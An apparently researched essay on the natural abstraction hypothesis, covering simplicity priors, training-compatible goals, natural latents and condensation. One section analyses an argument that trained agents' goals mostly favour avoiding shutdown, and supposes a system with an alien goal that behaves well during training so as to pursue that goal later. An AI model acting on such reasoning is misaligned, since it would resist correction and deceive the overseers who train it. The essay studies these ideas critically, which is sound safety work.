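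Leike and Hutter's priors are over environments, so applying their result to goals is an inference. But a similar construction works directly for goals. Any universal language for goals can be turned into a new one in which "1" means "guess the parity" and all other descriptions start with seven zeros. The parity goal then has a weight of 1/2 and the other goals together have at most 1/128, so parity has more than 98% of the total weight. If the old language needed 20 bits to describe the parity goal, no goal's shortest description has changed in length by more than 19 bits. The new language is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds.

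*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a good exploration method can help with AIXI's problem, since an agent that tries other actions can learn that it was wrong to fear them. The only equivalent for a measure over goals is to observe which goals agents actually have.

Nobody has found a neutral way to exclude such languages as unnatural. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's attempt to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another. It failed because it required a stable distribution over languages, and none exists. One could instead require a short interpreter between the chosen language and a reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference language. Averaging over all universal languages doesn't help either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows that this produces the same class of priors as choosing a single language, so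 someone still has to choose the weights in the average.

The remaining option is to accept only conclusions that hold in every universal language, which *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes as the normal practice in algorithmic information theory. For goals, this means giving up the comparison between colour and parity, but not every comparison. At the first vending machine, the weights on the different products make no difference, so the language that produced them doesn't either.

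### Are the abstractions already in the language?

A deeper objection is that using a simplicity prior on goals to explain natural abstractions is circular. The prior favours goals with short descriptions, but they are short in a language that already has words for those abstractions.

We can make this fairly precise for partitions. Suppose the language already includes a description of the states, their probabilities, the available actions and the agent's capacity. A short program can then take a goal, try every partition of the right size and output the best one, with some rule for ties. The best partition for a goal therefore has a description at most a constant longer than the goal's. Conversely, each partition is the best of its size for the goal of naming which of its groups the state is in, and describing that goal takes only a constant more than describing the partition. So, up to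 a constant, the partitions that are best for goals with short descriptions are those that have short descriptions in the language. We can't learn much from the prior about which words an agent would use if we had to supply the words to define the prior.

Soto's *Why does generalization work?* raises a physical version of the problem. Pressure is natural to track for someone who already tracks temperature, or who cares whether a person could survive in a room, but nothing in a list of particle positions singles it out. Soto's explanation is that we are patterns in the same particles. We can easily notice pressure, and it can kill us, because it shares a lot of information with the difference between a living and a dead human. The exact position of an electron is hard for us to track for the same reason that it almost never affects us.

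Soto suggests that observers made of quite different patterns could exist in the same particles and find their own regularities in what looks to us like noise. If someone shuffled all the positions in a simulation of our universe, we would struggle to find the molecules, though they would still be there. Soto agreed with a commenter's suggestion that homomorphic encryption, which lets computers process data while it is still scrambled, is an example.

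Another commenter asked for a mathematical universe that contained two such independent sets of patterns, each with its own agents, without simply being two separate universes side by side. Nobody in the discussion produced an example. Soto thought this was the right next question, but that making the patterns independent was in tension with making the example non-trivial.

### Physics as the language

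The main reply in that exchange is that some descriptions fit physics better than others. Things interact with what is near them, and information usually degrades as it passes through more interactions. Another commenter noted exceptions, such as long-range correlations during phase transitions. An agent that ignores this structure is at a disadvantage.

The commenter uses colour as an example. Visible light has wavelengths from about 400 to 800 nanometres, and "red" covers a continuous range at the long end. If "red" instead meant a scattered set of wavelengths such as 402, 505 and 780, a rough measurement would no longer be enough to recognise it. More precision takes more bits, and erasing each bit requires a minimum amount of energy.

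Sensor noise can cause far more errors for a scattered category than for one with a single boundary. Suppose all wavelengths between 400 and 800 nanometres are equally common and a sensor has an error of up to 10 nanometres. If "red" means anything above 600, the sensor misclassifies about 1% of the light, all of it near the boundary. If we instead divide the spectrum into 400 one-nanometre bands and call a random half of them "red", each reading is compatible with about 20 bands, roughly half of them red, so even the best guess is wrong about 41% of the time. The scattered category also takes nearly 400 bits to specify, compared with about nine for a single boundary.

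The commenter anticipated the reply that 505 and 780 might be neighbours to some other observer, and asked why they would be. That seems a fair question, because renaming the wavelengths takes no effort, but building a sensor that responds the same way to 505 and 780, and differently to everything in between, does. The philosopher Richard Swinburne similarly defended "green" against "grue" by pointing out that we can tell something is green without knowing the date. In the four-object world, a device with separate sensors for size and colour needs only one of them to report the colour, but needs both to report the parity.

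So locality gives us a reason, independent of our vocabulary, to treat parity differently from colour. However, it often fails to single out one abstraction. Size and colour, for example, are both easy to measure. In the pixel game from *Abstractions are not Natural*, the top half, the bottom half, the rim and the inner square are all connected regions of neighbouring pixels, so locality gives the two agents no reason to use the same ones.

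It also bears more directly on the resources an abstraction requires than on how common different goals are. An agent rewarded for recognising scattered wavelengths would still need the scattered category, along with a better sensor. Concluding that few agents are like this requires a further argument that whatever creates agents tends to avoid goals that take many resources to pursue.

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick offer a more general version of the argument from physics. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) summarises it as the claim that neural networks generalise because the problems people care about typically have Hamiltonians (functions that describe a system's energy) that are polynomials with few variables or low degree. The 2025 paper questions whether this kind of simplicity is the same as having a short symbolic description, since networks usually work with data in which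 some points are closer together than others, while a symbolic language can treat every item as unrelated to the rest. The argument also starts from the problems people care about, and Soto notes that Tegmark's paper makes the point, in another context, that which large-scale variables count as interesting depends on the observer.

### The bias of learning systems

Perhaps researchers don't have to choose a language, because learning systems already have one. If a neural network learns some functions more readily than others, researchers can measure which ones.

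Sterkenburg describes an experiment of this kind by Mingard and colleagues, published in 2025. They repeatedly set the weights of a small network at random and recorded which yes-or-no function of its inputs the network computed. Functions whose outputs a standard compression algorithm could shorten came up far more often than others, with probabilities that roughly followed 2 to the minus compressed length. Sterkenburg finds this interesting but doubts that it has much to do with a universal simplicity prior. It shows that certain networks share a bias with certain compression algorithms, but not which kinds of data that bias suits.

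The bias also varies between networks. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) reports an argument that the bias comes from the ReLU, a common component that replaces negative numbers with zero, and that it suits image classification but not data in tables. The way an agent receives its inputs matters too. The simplest kind of network adds up its inputs with different weights and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold. If the inputs are the digits for size and colour, it can compute size, colour or whether the object is big and red, but no choice of weights lets it compute parity. If the inputs are size and parity instead, it can compute parity but not colour. This is Goodman's problem again, except that here the agent's sensors determine which properties are simple.

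There are theoretical results too. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and store each weight with limited precision. The *weight norm* measures the overall size of the weights, and training methods often push it down. In suitable units, Musat proves, the smallest norm that lets such a network compute a function f approaches

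K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as f becomes more complex. The logarithm appears because a network can store information in *where* its non-zero weights are, so each of them can carry more than a fixed number of bits.

The theorem doesn't select a language, though, because changing the universal language shifts K(f) by at most a constant, which makes no difference to the formula in the limit. It therefore can't be used to determine whether colour or parity is simpler for a network. It also describes the best possible network, not the one that training finds. Musat's early results suggest that weights drawn at random from common distributions are unlikely to reproduce the universal prior over functions.

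Ebtekar and colleagues review further evidence, including a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that a disproportionate share of a wide network's possible weight settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. Ebtekar and colleagues add that narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, and that we don't yet know whether the bias extends to all short programs.

All of this work is about the functions that networks compute, and none of it measures their goals. A simple goal can require a complicated function. "Win at chess" is a short goal, but the function that chooses the winning moves is extremely complicated. A simple function, such as "always move the leftmost piece that can move", would be a poor way to pursue most goals. A bias towards simple functions might therefore favour crude habits over the pursuit of a simple goal, and researchers would have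 to study goals separately to find out whether it does.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose to replace absolute simplicity with accessibility. They measure the length of a program that can look things up in the observer's *information vantage point*, which is everything the observer already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, for example, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough to specify it for a reader who has memorised the play or knows where to find a copy. They prove that another predictor can do substantially better than Solomonoff induction from this vantage point only if its code contains information about the data that the observer lacks. This justifies using accessibility for prediction, where an observer can do no better than use what it has, but it doesn't show that accessible goals are more common.

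The proposal suggests a language for stating goals, the one available to the process that produces the agent. For a system trained on human writing, goals stated in human concepts would be short, because the training data contains words for those concepts. We might then expect the system to share many of our abstractions, but partly because it learned from us. A system trained only on particle detector readings would begin with a different vocabulary, so different goals might be short for it.

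## Should only the goals that people or training would produce count?

A simplicity prior gives some weight to every goal that anyone could write down, including many that no person or machine will ever have. A more practical proposal is to exclude those goals, so that "most agents" means most of the agents we are likely to meet. Nobody yet knows how likely each goal is, and this proposal is a rough substitute for that knowledge.

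One could count only goals that a person might plausibly have, only goals that evolution or a similar process would produce, or only goals that fit what an AI did during training. These classes overlap only partly. For example, a person could bet on whether a jar contains an odd number of grains of sand, but evolution is unlikely to make anyone care about this for its own sake.

### Goals that people have

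Lange and Kording (2025) argue in *Causality in the human niche* that the way people think about causes suits their environment, limitations and goals. On their account, human goals are coarse-grained. A hungry person wants food, and it largely doesn't matter which food, or how or where they eat it. Human goals are also compositional, meaning that people build them out of smaller goals. To cook, for example, someone first has to get the ingredients, which they can do in any order.

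Both features make it easier for agents to share abstractions. If there are 20 dishes and 10 places to eat them, a goal that scored every combination separately could require 200 groups, while the goal of relieving hunger requires only two, fed and not fed. Compositional goals also have parts in common. One cook may want soup and another a pie, but both need to know where the onions are.

Counting only these goals doesn't guarantee that agents will share an abstraction when they have little memory. A hungry person and a cold person both have coarse-grained goals, but an agent with one bit of memory can keep track of food or warmth, not both. The restriction also doesn't exclude parity, which one can build from size and colour.

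Lange and Kording cite a 2016 model by Velez-Ginorio and colleagues that represents human goals as programs combining abstract states. The model captured much of how people infer each other's goals from their actions. Lange and Kording also cite Colas and colleagues, who used language-like combinations of ideas to guide an artificial agent's exploration and found that this worked well in an open-ended environment. This is fairly indirect evidence about what people want, because the 2016 model describes the goals that people attribute to each other and the exploration result shows what is useful to a machine. Neither study measured how common different human goals are.

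Even one person may need several abstractions of the same object. In another of Lange and Kording's examples, someone planning a trip thinks of a bicycle as a means of transport and compares it with the bus. If a tyre goes flat on the way, the bicycle's mechanical details become relevant. So people with the same goals share a stock of concepts and use a few at a time. This fits the version of the natural abstraction hypothesis in which each system uses a subset of a common set.

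As with simplicity priors, using human goals to explain why human concepts are natural is somewhat circular. But the circularity matters less for predictions about AI systems that work for people. A robot that has to make dinner needs some concept of food, regardless of why people have one.

### Goals that evolution would produce

Soto's exchange with Wentworth may explain why human goals are like this. An agent can only track differences that it can work out from its senses. Soto argued, and Wentworth agreed, that evolved agents should mostly have goals about things they can track, since the mechanisms for pursuing any other goal would be useless. An animal that cared about the position of one electron in a distant rock could do nothing about it, so natural selection would not favor whatever made it care.

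Economists have made a related argument about food. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, the abstract of a seminar at Simon Fraser University, proposes that evolution didn't make us care about offspring alone because evolutionary history and individual experience provide different information. A long evolutionary history has established that food is advantageous, but only the individual can find out where the food is today.

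Suppose an animal sees a berry on its left and a pebble on its right. If it cared only about offspring and didn't know that berries would help it have any, it could do no better than choose at random, but if it likes berries, it only has to see where they are. The best goal for evolution to build in is therefore one about something the animal can recognise. Slides on the same work, *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012), list the implication that people sometimes sacrifice offspring for other goods, even though this works against reproduction.

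This argument supports goals about berries over goals about electrons, but it doesn't show that all evolved agents will recognise the same things. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a forum post from May 2026, compares shared abstractions to the similar body shapes of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs. These animals had very different ancestors, but all needed to swim fast without wasting energy. Squid and octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no spine and evolved quite different shapes. The post predicts that agents will share abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, and that this convergence may be fragile when those conditions change.

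Senses and size are among those conditions. According to the post, agents that rely on vision learn different abstractions from those that rely on sonar or smell, and human models of the world centre on things that measure about a metre, last about a second or weigh about a kilogram. One commenter replied that agents with different senses should still share many abstractions, though each would have a few of its own. *An Ontology of Representations* also argues that the pressures towards convergence depend on scale and on the observer, but adds that the structure of the world over time constrains learning more than people who attribute convergence to shared data alone tend to allow.

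If there are observers made of quite different patterns, as Soto speculated in *Why does generalization work?*, evolution would have given them goals about patterns that *they* can track. So the argument from evolution connects an agent's goals to its own senses, and connecting them to human senses takes a further argument.

### Systems that improve by small steps

Wentworth's reference class is distributed systems produced by local selection pressures. It includes systems with many parts that improve through small changes, such as animals under evolution and neural networks under gradient descent, the standard way to train them.

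He gave this definition in a comment on *Take 5*, a forum post about the ways learning systems can miss useful abstractions. When a neural network finds one way to solve a problem, training may not push it to find another, because a second solution wouldn't improve its score. This is called gradient starvation. If this effect is strong, the abstractions a network learns depend heavily on where its training started. The post calls such systems lazy and applies the word to people too.

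Suppose the training data in the four-object world contains only big red objects and small blue ones. A network that learns to recognise red can get every answer right without learning anything about size. Another network that starts with slightly different settings may learn size instead. Both networks belong to Wentworth's class and had the same training, but they have different abstractions.

*Take 5* distinguishes abstractions that most agents would find useful from those that an agent can't do certain tasks without. Wentworth placed his own meaning between the two. He counts an abstraction as natural if systems in the class converge on it. It needn't be indispensable, but being useful isn't enough, because small steps may never lead to it. Judging by those two networks in the example, neither size nor colour would qualify, which shortens the list of natural abstractions but doesn't undermine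 the definition. *Take 5* suggests that the indispensable abstractions are probably things like "discrete object", and nothing nearly as specific as human values.

Membership in the class also depends on how a system came about, not on what it wants. Engineers with a good enough microscope could train a network to care about the arrangement of molecules, again by small steps. Whether many such systems exist depends on what people choose to reward.

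*Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* defines naturalness using a class of learning algorithms instead of goals. A concept is more natural the more strongly it is favoured by the built-in tendencies of algorithms that can learn our universe efficiently. The algorithms still need weights, which the post makes inversely proportional to how efficiently they learn. Taken literally, this gives the worst learners the most weight. The intended weighting is presumably the reverse, but even then someone has to decide how to measure efficiency and how to count algorithms that are nearly the same.

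### Goals that fit an AI's training

A class of goals based on training can be defined more exactly. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) assumes that an AI trained by reward and penalty learns a goal, represented as a reward for each state of the world. This goal may differ from the reward function used in training. Its *training-compatible goal set* contains every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available.

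Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to reach a coin. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent behaves the same way whether its goal is to get the coin or to get to the end. When Langosco and colleagues (2022) moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

The four-object world works in the same way. There are 16 possible yes-or-no questions about the four objects, if we count two questions as the same when they have the same answers. Suppose the agent sees only big red objects, for which the right answer is "yes", and small blue ones, for which it is "no". Four questions fit these answers:

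| Question | Big blue object | Small red object |
|---|---|---|
| Is it big? | Yes | No |
| Is it red? | No | Yes |
| Is it big and red? | No | No |
| Is it big or red? | Yes | Yes |

Parity is no longer on the list, because its two digits match in both training objects, so the agent would have to give both objects the same answer. Training therefore separates parity from size and colour, which symmetry and bits could not do, but it doesn't separate size from colour. If the four goals are equally likely, a quarter of the agents will need each abstraction, and no abstraction will be best for most of them.

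Krakovna and Kramar likewise assume, for goals in general, that training draws one at random from the compatible set, with equal chances. They use this assumption to study an agent that can either shut down or carry on in a situation it never met in training.

The agent gets a reward for shutting down only once, but it can visit some other states repeatedly. Each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a constant factor. If that factor is 0.9, a state that the agent reaches on its tenth step and never leaves is worth about 3.9 times its reward. If the factor is 0.5, even a state reached on the third step is worth only half its reward. The argument needs states that are worth more than their reward.

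Suppose there are n such states and the agent's goal makes shutdown the best choice. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of these states makes carrying on better, and none of the swaps affects the agent's training. By the permutation argument, at least n times as many compatible goals favour carrying on as favour shutdown. With nine such states, at least 90% of the compatible goals that favour one or the other favour carrying on.

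The argument here applies only to states the agent didn't visit in training. Krakovna and Kramar list several simplifying assumptions, including that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it visited in training. The non-negative reward assumption matters because an agent that loses points at every step might score higher by stopping.

The proof also seems to need a condition that isn't on their list. They assume that swapping the rewards of unseen states leaves a goal compatible with training. This is true in CoinRun if the test levels are separate from the training levels. But suppose the agent walked past a door in training and never opened it. If a swap puts a large reward behind that door, opening it would have been the best thing to do in training, so the new goal no longer fits what the agent did.

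### Does training choose evenly?

There is good reason to doubt that training is equally likely to produce any function that fits the data. If a network were equally likely to learn any of the four questions in the table, it would answer "yes" to a big blue object half of the time. With yes-or-no labels, an even draw from all the functions that fit the training data would do no better than chance on new examples. Real networks often do much better. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* says their main strength is that they consistently find a much smaller set of functions than the training data requires.

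The CoinRun result supports the same conclusion. Krakovna and Kramar mention only goals about the coin and goals about the end of the level, but their definition of compatible goals includes many more. Most of these assign unrelated rewards to the states of a new level, so agents pursuing them would go to many different places. The trained agent instead competently went to the end of the level. Training evidently favoured a goal, or at least a habit, that extends from familiar levels to new ones in a simple way.

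This weakens the shutdown argument, since the swaps turn orderly goals into disorderly ones that training may be much less likely to produce. It is more favourable to shared abstractions. "The end of the level" is a human concept, and the people who ran the experiment could recognise what the agent was doing. The agent shared an abstraction with them without having the goal they intended. However, the designers of a simple video game put only a few things in it, so there was less room for an alien goal than elsewhere.

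For large language models, the question is more open. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 3 as a test case. Some people believe that it learned a fairly general abstraction of goodness in training. The post considers two explanations. One is that the abstraction is natural in a strong sense, so a capable system trained on human data would tend to arrive at something close to it. The other is that Opus 3 agrees with people in a great many ordinary cases only because its data and training were similar to theirs, so strong optimisation could find and exploit the cases where they differ.

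The post compares this with image classifiers, which can recognise an apple correctly but label it a toaster after someone makes a barely visible change to the image. The author says they don't know which explanation is right for goodness, and the post offers no experiment that would show this. One commenter doubted that "good" as humans know it is a natural abstraction at all. Another thought that human cultures might share it because humans evolved as social primates that cooperate with non-relatives, but that intelligent insects living in colonies might not.

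### What happens to the goals left out

Restricting the class of goals makes convergence easier to defend, because the remaining goals are mostly about things people already have concepts for, but it also makes the claim less surprising. A commenter on the 2026 post wrote that the pressures agents share should be nearly universal ones, namely to predict well and to use time and space efficiently. If agents had to share more than that, the hypothesis would be weaker in the sense the commenter cared about. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly argues that results resting on substantial assumptions about an agent's final goals give only limited support to the claim that power is useful for a *wide* range of them.

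The more serious drawback is that the claim then doesn't cover agents outside the class, such as Soto's AI with a goal about "molecular squiggles". If we define "most agents" as those with goals that people can recognise, that AI's abstractions can't make the claim false, however strange they are. But a plan to find human concepts inside an AI may be needed most when the AI's goal is strange.

Suppose 1% of trained systems have such a goal, and that misunderstanding one of them does 1,000 times as much harm as misunderstanding an ordinary system. The unusual systems then account for about 91% of the expected harm. Convergence among the other 99% would be real and useful for everyday work, but most of the expected harm would remain. A safety argument therefore has to weight goals by how much harm is at stake as well as by how common they are.

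One could reply that the unusual share is much smaller than 1%. Soto himself raised the possibility that a system trained on human-scale tasks would find it hard to develop a very alien goal. The system's concepts would be about human-scale things, so the goal might never form. If it did form, the system might lack the concepts to pursue it well, and further training would remove the goal.

That seems plausible for a goal that makes the system perform badly. But training can only remove a goal through the behaviour it causes. A system that wanted a certain arrangement of molecules, and expected to get it later by doing its job well now, could behave just like one that wanted to do its job, so both goals could be in the training-compatible set. Wentworth's other answer is that a generally intelligent agent can pick up any natural abstraction when it needs to. That would help people understand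 the squiggles once they knew to look for them, but it doesn't make the squiggles one of the things that most agents track.

### Would an AI learn what "kosher" means?

Restricting goals also raises a problem because some concepts matter a great deal to some people and not at all to others. A commenter on Soto's exchange thought that the most basic human goals might be expressible in natural abstractions, because those goals had to support survival and reproduction. The commenter was less sure about cultural values, and asked whether anyone but a religious Jew would naturally develop the concept of a kosher animal.

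Under Jewish dietary law, a land animal is kosher only if it has split hooves and chews the cud, so cows qualify and pigs don't. Very few goals depend directly on this concept, even among human goals. A farmer may care about hooves and a vet about digestion, but neither has much reason to combine the two traits and group all other land animals together. An alien biologist who studied Earth's animals but not its people could easily do without the concept.

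An agent that has to predict people is in a different position. Suppose a caterer's AI predicts whether each guest will choose beef or pork. Most guests are equally likely to choose either, but 2% keep kosher, and the AI knows which ones they are. If the beef is kosher, knowing the rule raises its accuracy for those guests from 50% to 100%, and its overall accuracy by one percentage point. An AI with memory to spare should learn the rule. This holds whether the AI ultimately wants satisfied guests, money or molecular squiggles, as long as it needs the predictions to get them.

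A concept that began as one group's convention can become useful to agents that don't share the group's values, because the group's behaviour affects the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* similarly predicts that aliens would be more likely to have concepts like money and promises if they studied Earth or trained on human data. Whether an agent has such concepts may depend more on how much it deals with people than on whether its goal resembles a human one.

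But the AI may learn less than the whole concept. To predict orders from an ordinary menu, it only has to know that certain guests avoid pork and shellfish. This list gives the same answers as the actual rule for that menu, but it doesn't tell the AI that giraffe is allowed because it has split hooves and chews the cud.

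## Can an abstraction be natural without reference to goals?

An AI that has to predict what people order may need the concept of kosher food, whatever its goals are. If prediction alone can make a concept necessary, perhaps we could define natural abstractions by the structure of what agents predict, without assuming a distribution over goals.

The most developed definition of this kind is the *natural latent*. A latent variable is something an agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe, such as the bias of a coin. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one agent can be sure that its latent variables have counterparts in another agent's model. Their definition and proofs don't mention a utility function.

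### Two batches of tosses

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and tosses it nine times in the morning and nine times in the afternoon. Call the two batches of results X₁ and X₂, and let Λ be the kind of coin. Λ is a natural latent over the two batches if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. Once you know the kind of coin, the morning's tosses tell you nothing more about the afternoon's.
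- *Redundancy*: each batch is enough to determine Λ without the other.

Mediation holds exactly here. Redundancy holds approximately, because a batch with mostly heads almost always comes from the first kind of coin. On average, seeing one batch reduces uncertainty about the kind of coin from 1 bit to about 0.005 bits.

Suppose Alice explains the tosses with Λ, and Bob makes the same predictions about them using a different latent variable that also satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Bob's variable must then determine Alice's.

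This is easiest to see if each batch always reveals the kind of coin. Suppose some value of Bob's variable didn't determine the kind. The batches are independent given that value, so the morning's tosses could reveal one kind and the afternoon's the other. But that's impossible, because both batches come from the same coin. So every value of Bob's variable must determine the kind.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about Λ that remains for someone who knows Bob's variable is at most

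ε_med + 2ε_red

where ε_med is the dependence between the batches that Bob's variable fails to explain, and ε_red is the uncertainty about Λ that one batch leaves, both in bits. If Bob's variable explains all the dependence, the limit for the coin is about 0.009 bits. Anyone who could read Bob's variable would then misidentify the coin less than 0.5% of the time.

The converse also holds. Bob could use either the morning's tosses or the afternoon's as his variable, since once he knows either set, nothing about it is left to vary. For Alice's guarantee to cover every variable Bob might use, each set must therefore determine her variable on its own. This is the redundancy condition, so among variables that satisfy mediation, only natural latents have the guarantee.

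In Wentworth and Lorell's own example, the coin can have any bias between 0 and 1, and each of the two batches has 1,000 tosses. No finite batch determines the exact bias, so they ask how well the bias determines whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about this, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

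### A proof that failed

The redundancy condition above defines a *deterministic* natural latent. *Calculating natural latents via resampling* explains that the condition for a *stochastic* one is weaker: any single observable must give about the same information about Λ as all of them together. For example, Λ could combine the kind of coin with the result of an unrelated toss that nobody saw. This variable is approximately a stochastic natural latent but not a deterministic one, because neither batch reveals the result of that toss.

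In this case, we can drop the unrelated toss. A forum post from August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, claimed to prove that something similar always works, so that if a stochastic natural latent exists to within some error, a deterministic one exists with a comparable error. According to a note added later, one step of the proof was invalid and couldn't be repaired.

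Lorell (2025) reports in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an error in a related proof by Lorell and Wentworth. Lorell proved a replacement result using a different measure of the distance between probability distributions. Harwood wrote in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that he and Gillen were still trying to prove the original conjecture.

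A year later, the note on the August post now announces a new proof. The error in the related proof went unnoticed for about six weeks until Gillen and Harwood found it, so it seems wise to wait for others to check the new proof before relying on it. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't depend on whether the new proof is correct. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* distinguishes an older version of the theorem, for stochastic latents, from the 2025 version, for deterministic latents.

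### What Alice and Bob already share

Alice and Bob have to assign exactly the same probabilities to the tosses, though they can disagree about everything else. The error formula covers only imperfect mediation and redundancy, so it doesn't apply when their predictions differ. An AI that predicted the same data much better than we do wouldn't meet the requirement of identical probabilities.

They also have to divide the data into the same parts. Suppose someone draws two coins from the bag and tosses each one nine times on Monday and nine on Tuesday. If we divide the results by day, the natural latent is which kind each coin is, 2 bits in all. If we divide them by coin, the two parts are independent, so there is nothing for a latent variable to explain.

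How good a natural latent is also depends on the size of the parts. The kind of coin is a poor natural latent over single tosses, because one toss leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about it, but a good one over batches of nine. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500, because their error bound grows with the number of parts.

Even if the agents agree on all this, a natural latent may not exist. An exact one exists only if some feature of the first part always matches a feature of the second, and the parts are independent given that feature. Two single tosses of a coin from the bag have no exact natural latent, because they are related, matching 82% of the time, but neither tells us anything certain about the other. Wentworth and Lorell expect most interesting natural latents to be approximate, such as the temperature of a gas, which we can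 estimate from any moderately large piece of it.

Translation also doesn't require Bob to use Alice's variable. If Bob's variable is the complete list of the morning's tosses, he could work out the kind of coin from it, but he may never do so. The theorem doesn't limit how hard that inference can be, and would still apply if he kept the list in a cipher that took centuries to break.

Bob might not need a variable that satisfies mediation. If he only wants to know whether the third toss landed heads, he can remember that result and ignore the coin.

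Wentworth and Lorell expect many systems to use natural latents, but they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem. A system that has to predict some observables from others with limited bandwidth has a reason to keep the smallest variable that explains how they are connected. If a system's reasoning has to survive the loss of individual inputs, it has a reason to track what all the inputs have in common. Both reasons depend on what the system has to do, and therefore on its goals.

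### Choosing what to observe

The choice of observables can determine which abstraction is natural, just as the choice of goals can. In the four-object world, suppose two instruments examine the same object, and each reports its size along with unrelated noise. The size is then a natural latent over the two reports. If both report the colour instead, the natural latent is colour, and if both report whether the size and colour digits match, it is parity.

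We can make any partition a natural latent by letting both instruments report which group the object is in. This is similar to the earlier result that every partition is the only best one of its size for some goal. If both instruments report size and colour, the natural latent is the complete description of the object, and size no longer qualifies because it doesn't explain why the reports agree about colour.

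It is reasonable to reply that nature contains few instruments that measure only parity, but this replaces a claim about most goals with a claim about most observables, which also depends on how we weight them. According to *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable*, a latent variable should help to predict each of "the observables you care about". The sum in the title counts every observable once, so it depends on how we list them. Mutual information is itself already a weighted sum over decision problems.

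### Condensation and its questions

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation*, published in 2025, covers more complicated cases, in which different variables explain different parts of the data. *Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) describes the theory's central claim as roughly that there is a right answer to what the concepts in a dataset are.

Demski (2025) explains the theory in *Condensation* with an information desk. Visitors may ask several questions at once. The clerk keeps the answers in notebooks tagged with questions, and has to fetch every notebook tagged with any question the visitor asks. Only the amount of text fetched matters, so it can help to put information that several answers share in a separate notebook. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a notebook on differential equations can serve questions about either.

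In Eisenstat's theory, the notebooks represent latent variables and the answers represent the *given variables*. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches only as many bits as the answers contain. Eisenstat proves that any two perfect condensations of the same given variables must match, in that the combined contents of a notebook and all notebooks with its tags plus others determine the contents of the corresponding collection in the other system.

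*A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case. It also gives an example with more structure, in which 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. A good condensation has a variable for the centre of each cluster and group. It works well when a point or a small set of points is enough to estimate the variables behind it.

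Demski points out that in the best case it doesn't matter how likely each question is, because the same notebooks are best for every set of questions. This is like the case where one abstraction is best for every goal in the support. However, a perfect condensation doesn't always exist. The four-object world doesn't have one if visitors can ask about size, colour and parity.

In a perfect condensation, everything in a shared notebook must be recoverable from any one of the answers that the notebook is used for. No two of the three features share any information, so the shared notebooks would be empty. The clerk would need a separate one-bit notebook for each feature and would fetch 3 bits for a visitor who asked about all three, although any two of the answers determine the third. The table shows how many bits the clerk fetches under three arrangements.

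| Notebooks | Size only | Colour only | Parity only | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and colour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Size and parity | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Size, colour and parity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Information in the answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each arrangement wastes one bit on a different request, so the one that wastes the fewest bits on average depends on which request is the least common. The notebooks for size and colour are perfect if nobody can ask about parity, and the notebooks for size and parity are perfect if nobody can ask about colour. We can use the theory to find the right concepts only after someone supplies the list of questions.

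Demski suggests interpreting the given variables as "questions of interest to us". In a later post, *Condensation and relevance* (2026), he compares them to the readings of scientific instruments and notes that natural latents also start from agreement on a few such variables. The agents must agree that the variables exist, but needn't agree on every question about them.

Demski also notes that condensation ignores the cost of computation, and that the rule for fetching notebooks is hard to justify except by the results it makes possible. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) asks for less artificial examples and describes cases in which agreement may be looser. For instance, suppose two people model a random walk, a quantity that moves up or down by a random step each time, and each records its value at a few moments. If they choose different moments, their variables won't correspond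 one to one. At best, a few of one person's variables will nearly determine each of the other's.

According to Demski, Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective and is more interested in what agents have in common than in a universally correct way to represent the world. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this view; it gives conditions under which one set of latent variables is correct.

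### A gas and a single particle

Physics may restrict which variables an agent can usefully track, whatever its goals. Soto and Wentworth argued about this in 2024. The pressure of a gas is a standard example of a natural abstraction, but Soto proposed an agent that cares only about the exact position of one particle in the gas.

Wentworth replied that pressure would still be natural for this agent. Suppose it measures the gas now and wants to predict where the particle will be later. If the two times aren't too close together, pressure, volume and temperature summarise nearly everything about the gas now that affects its later state, which includes the particle's position.

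Soto objected that pressure gives the agent no information about where the particle is. The particles are all alike, so at any given pressure this one could be anywhere in the container. Sorting the possible states of the gas by pressure is therefore unrelated to sorting them by the particle's position.

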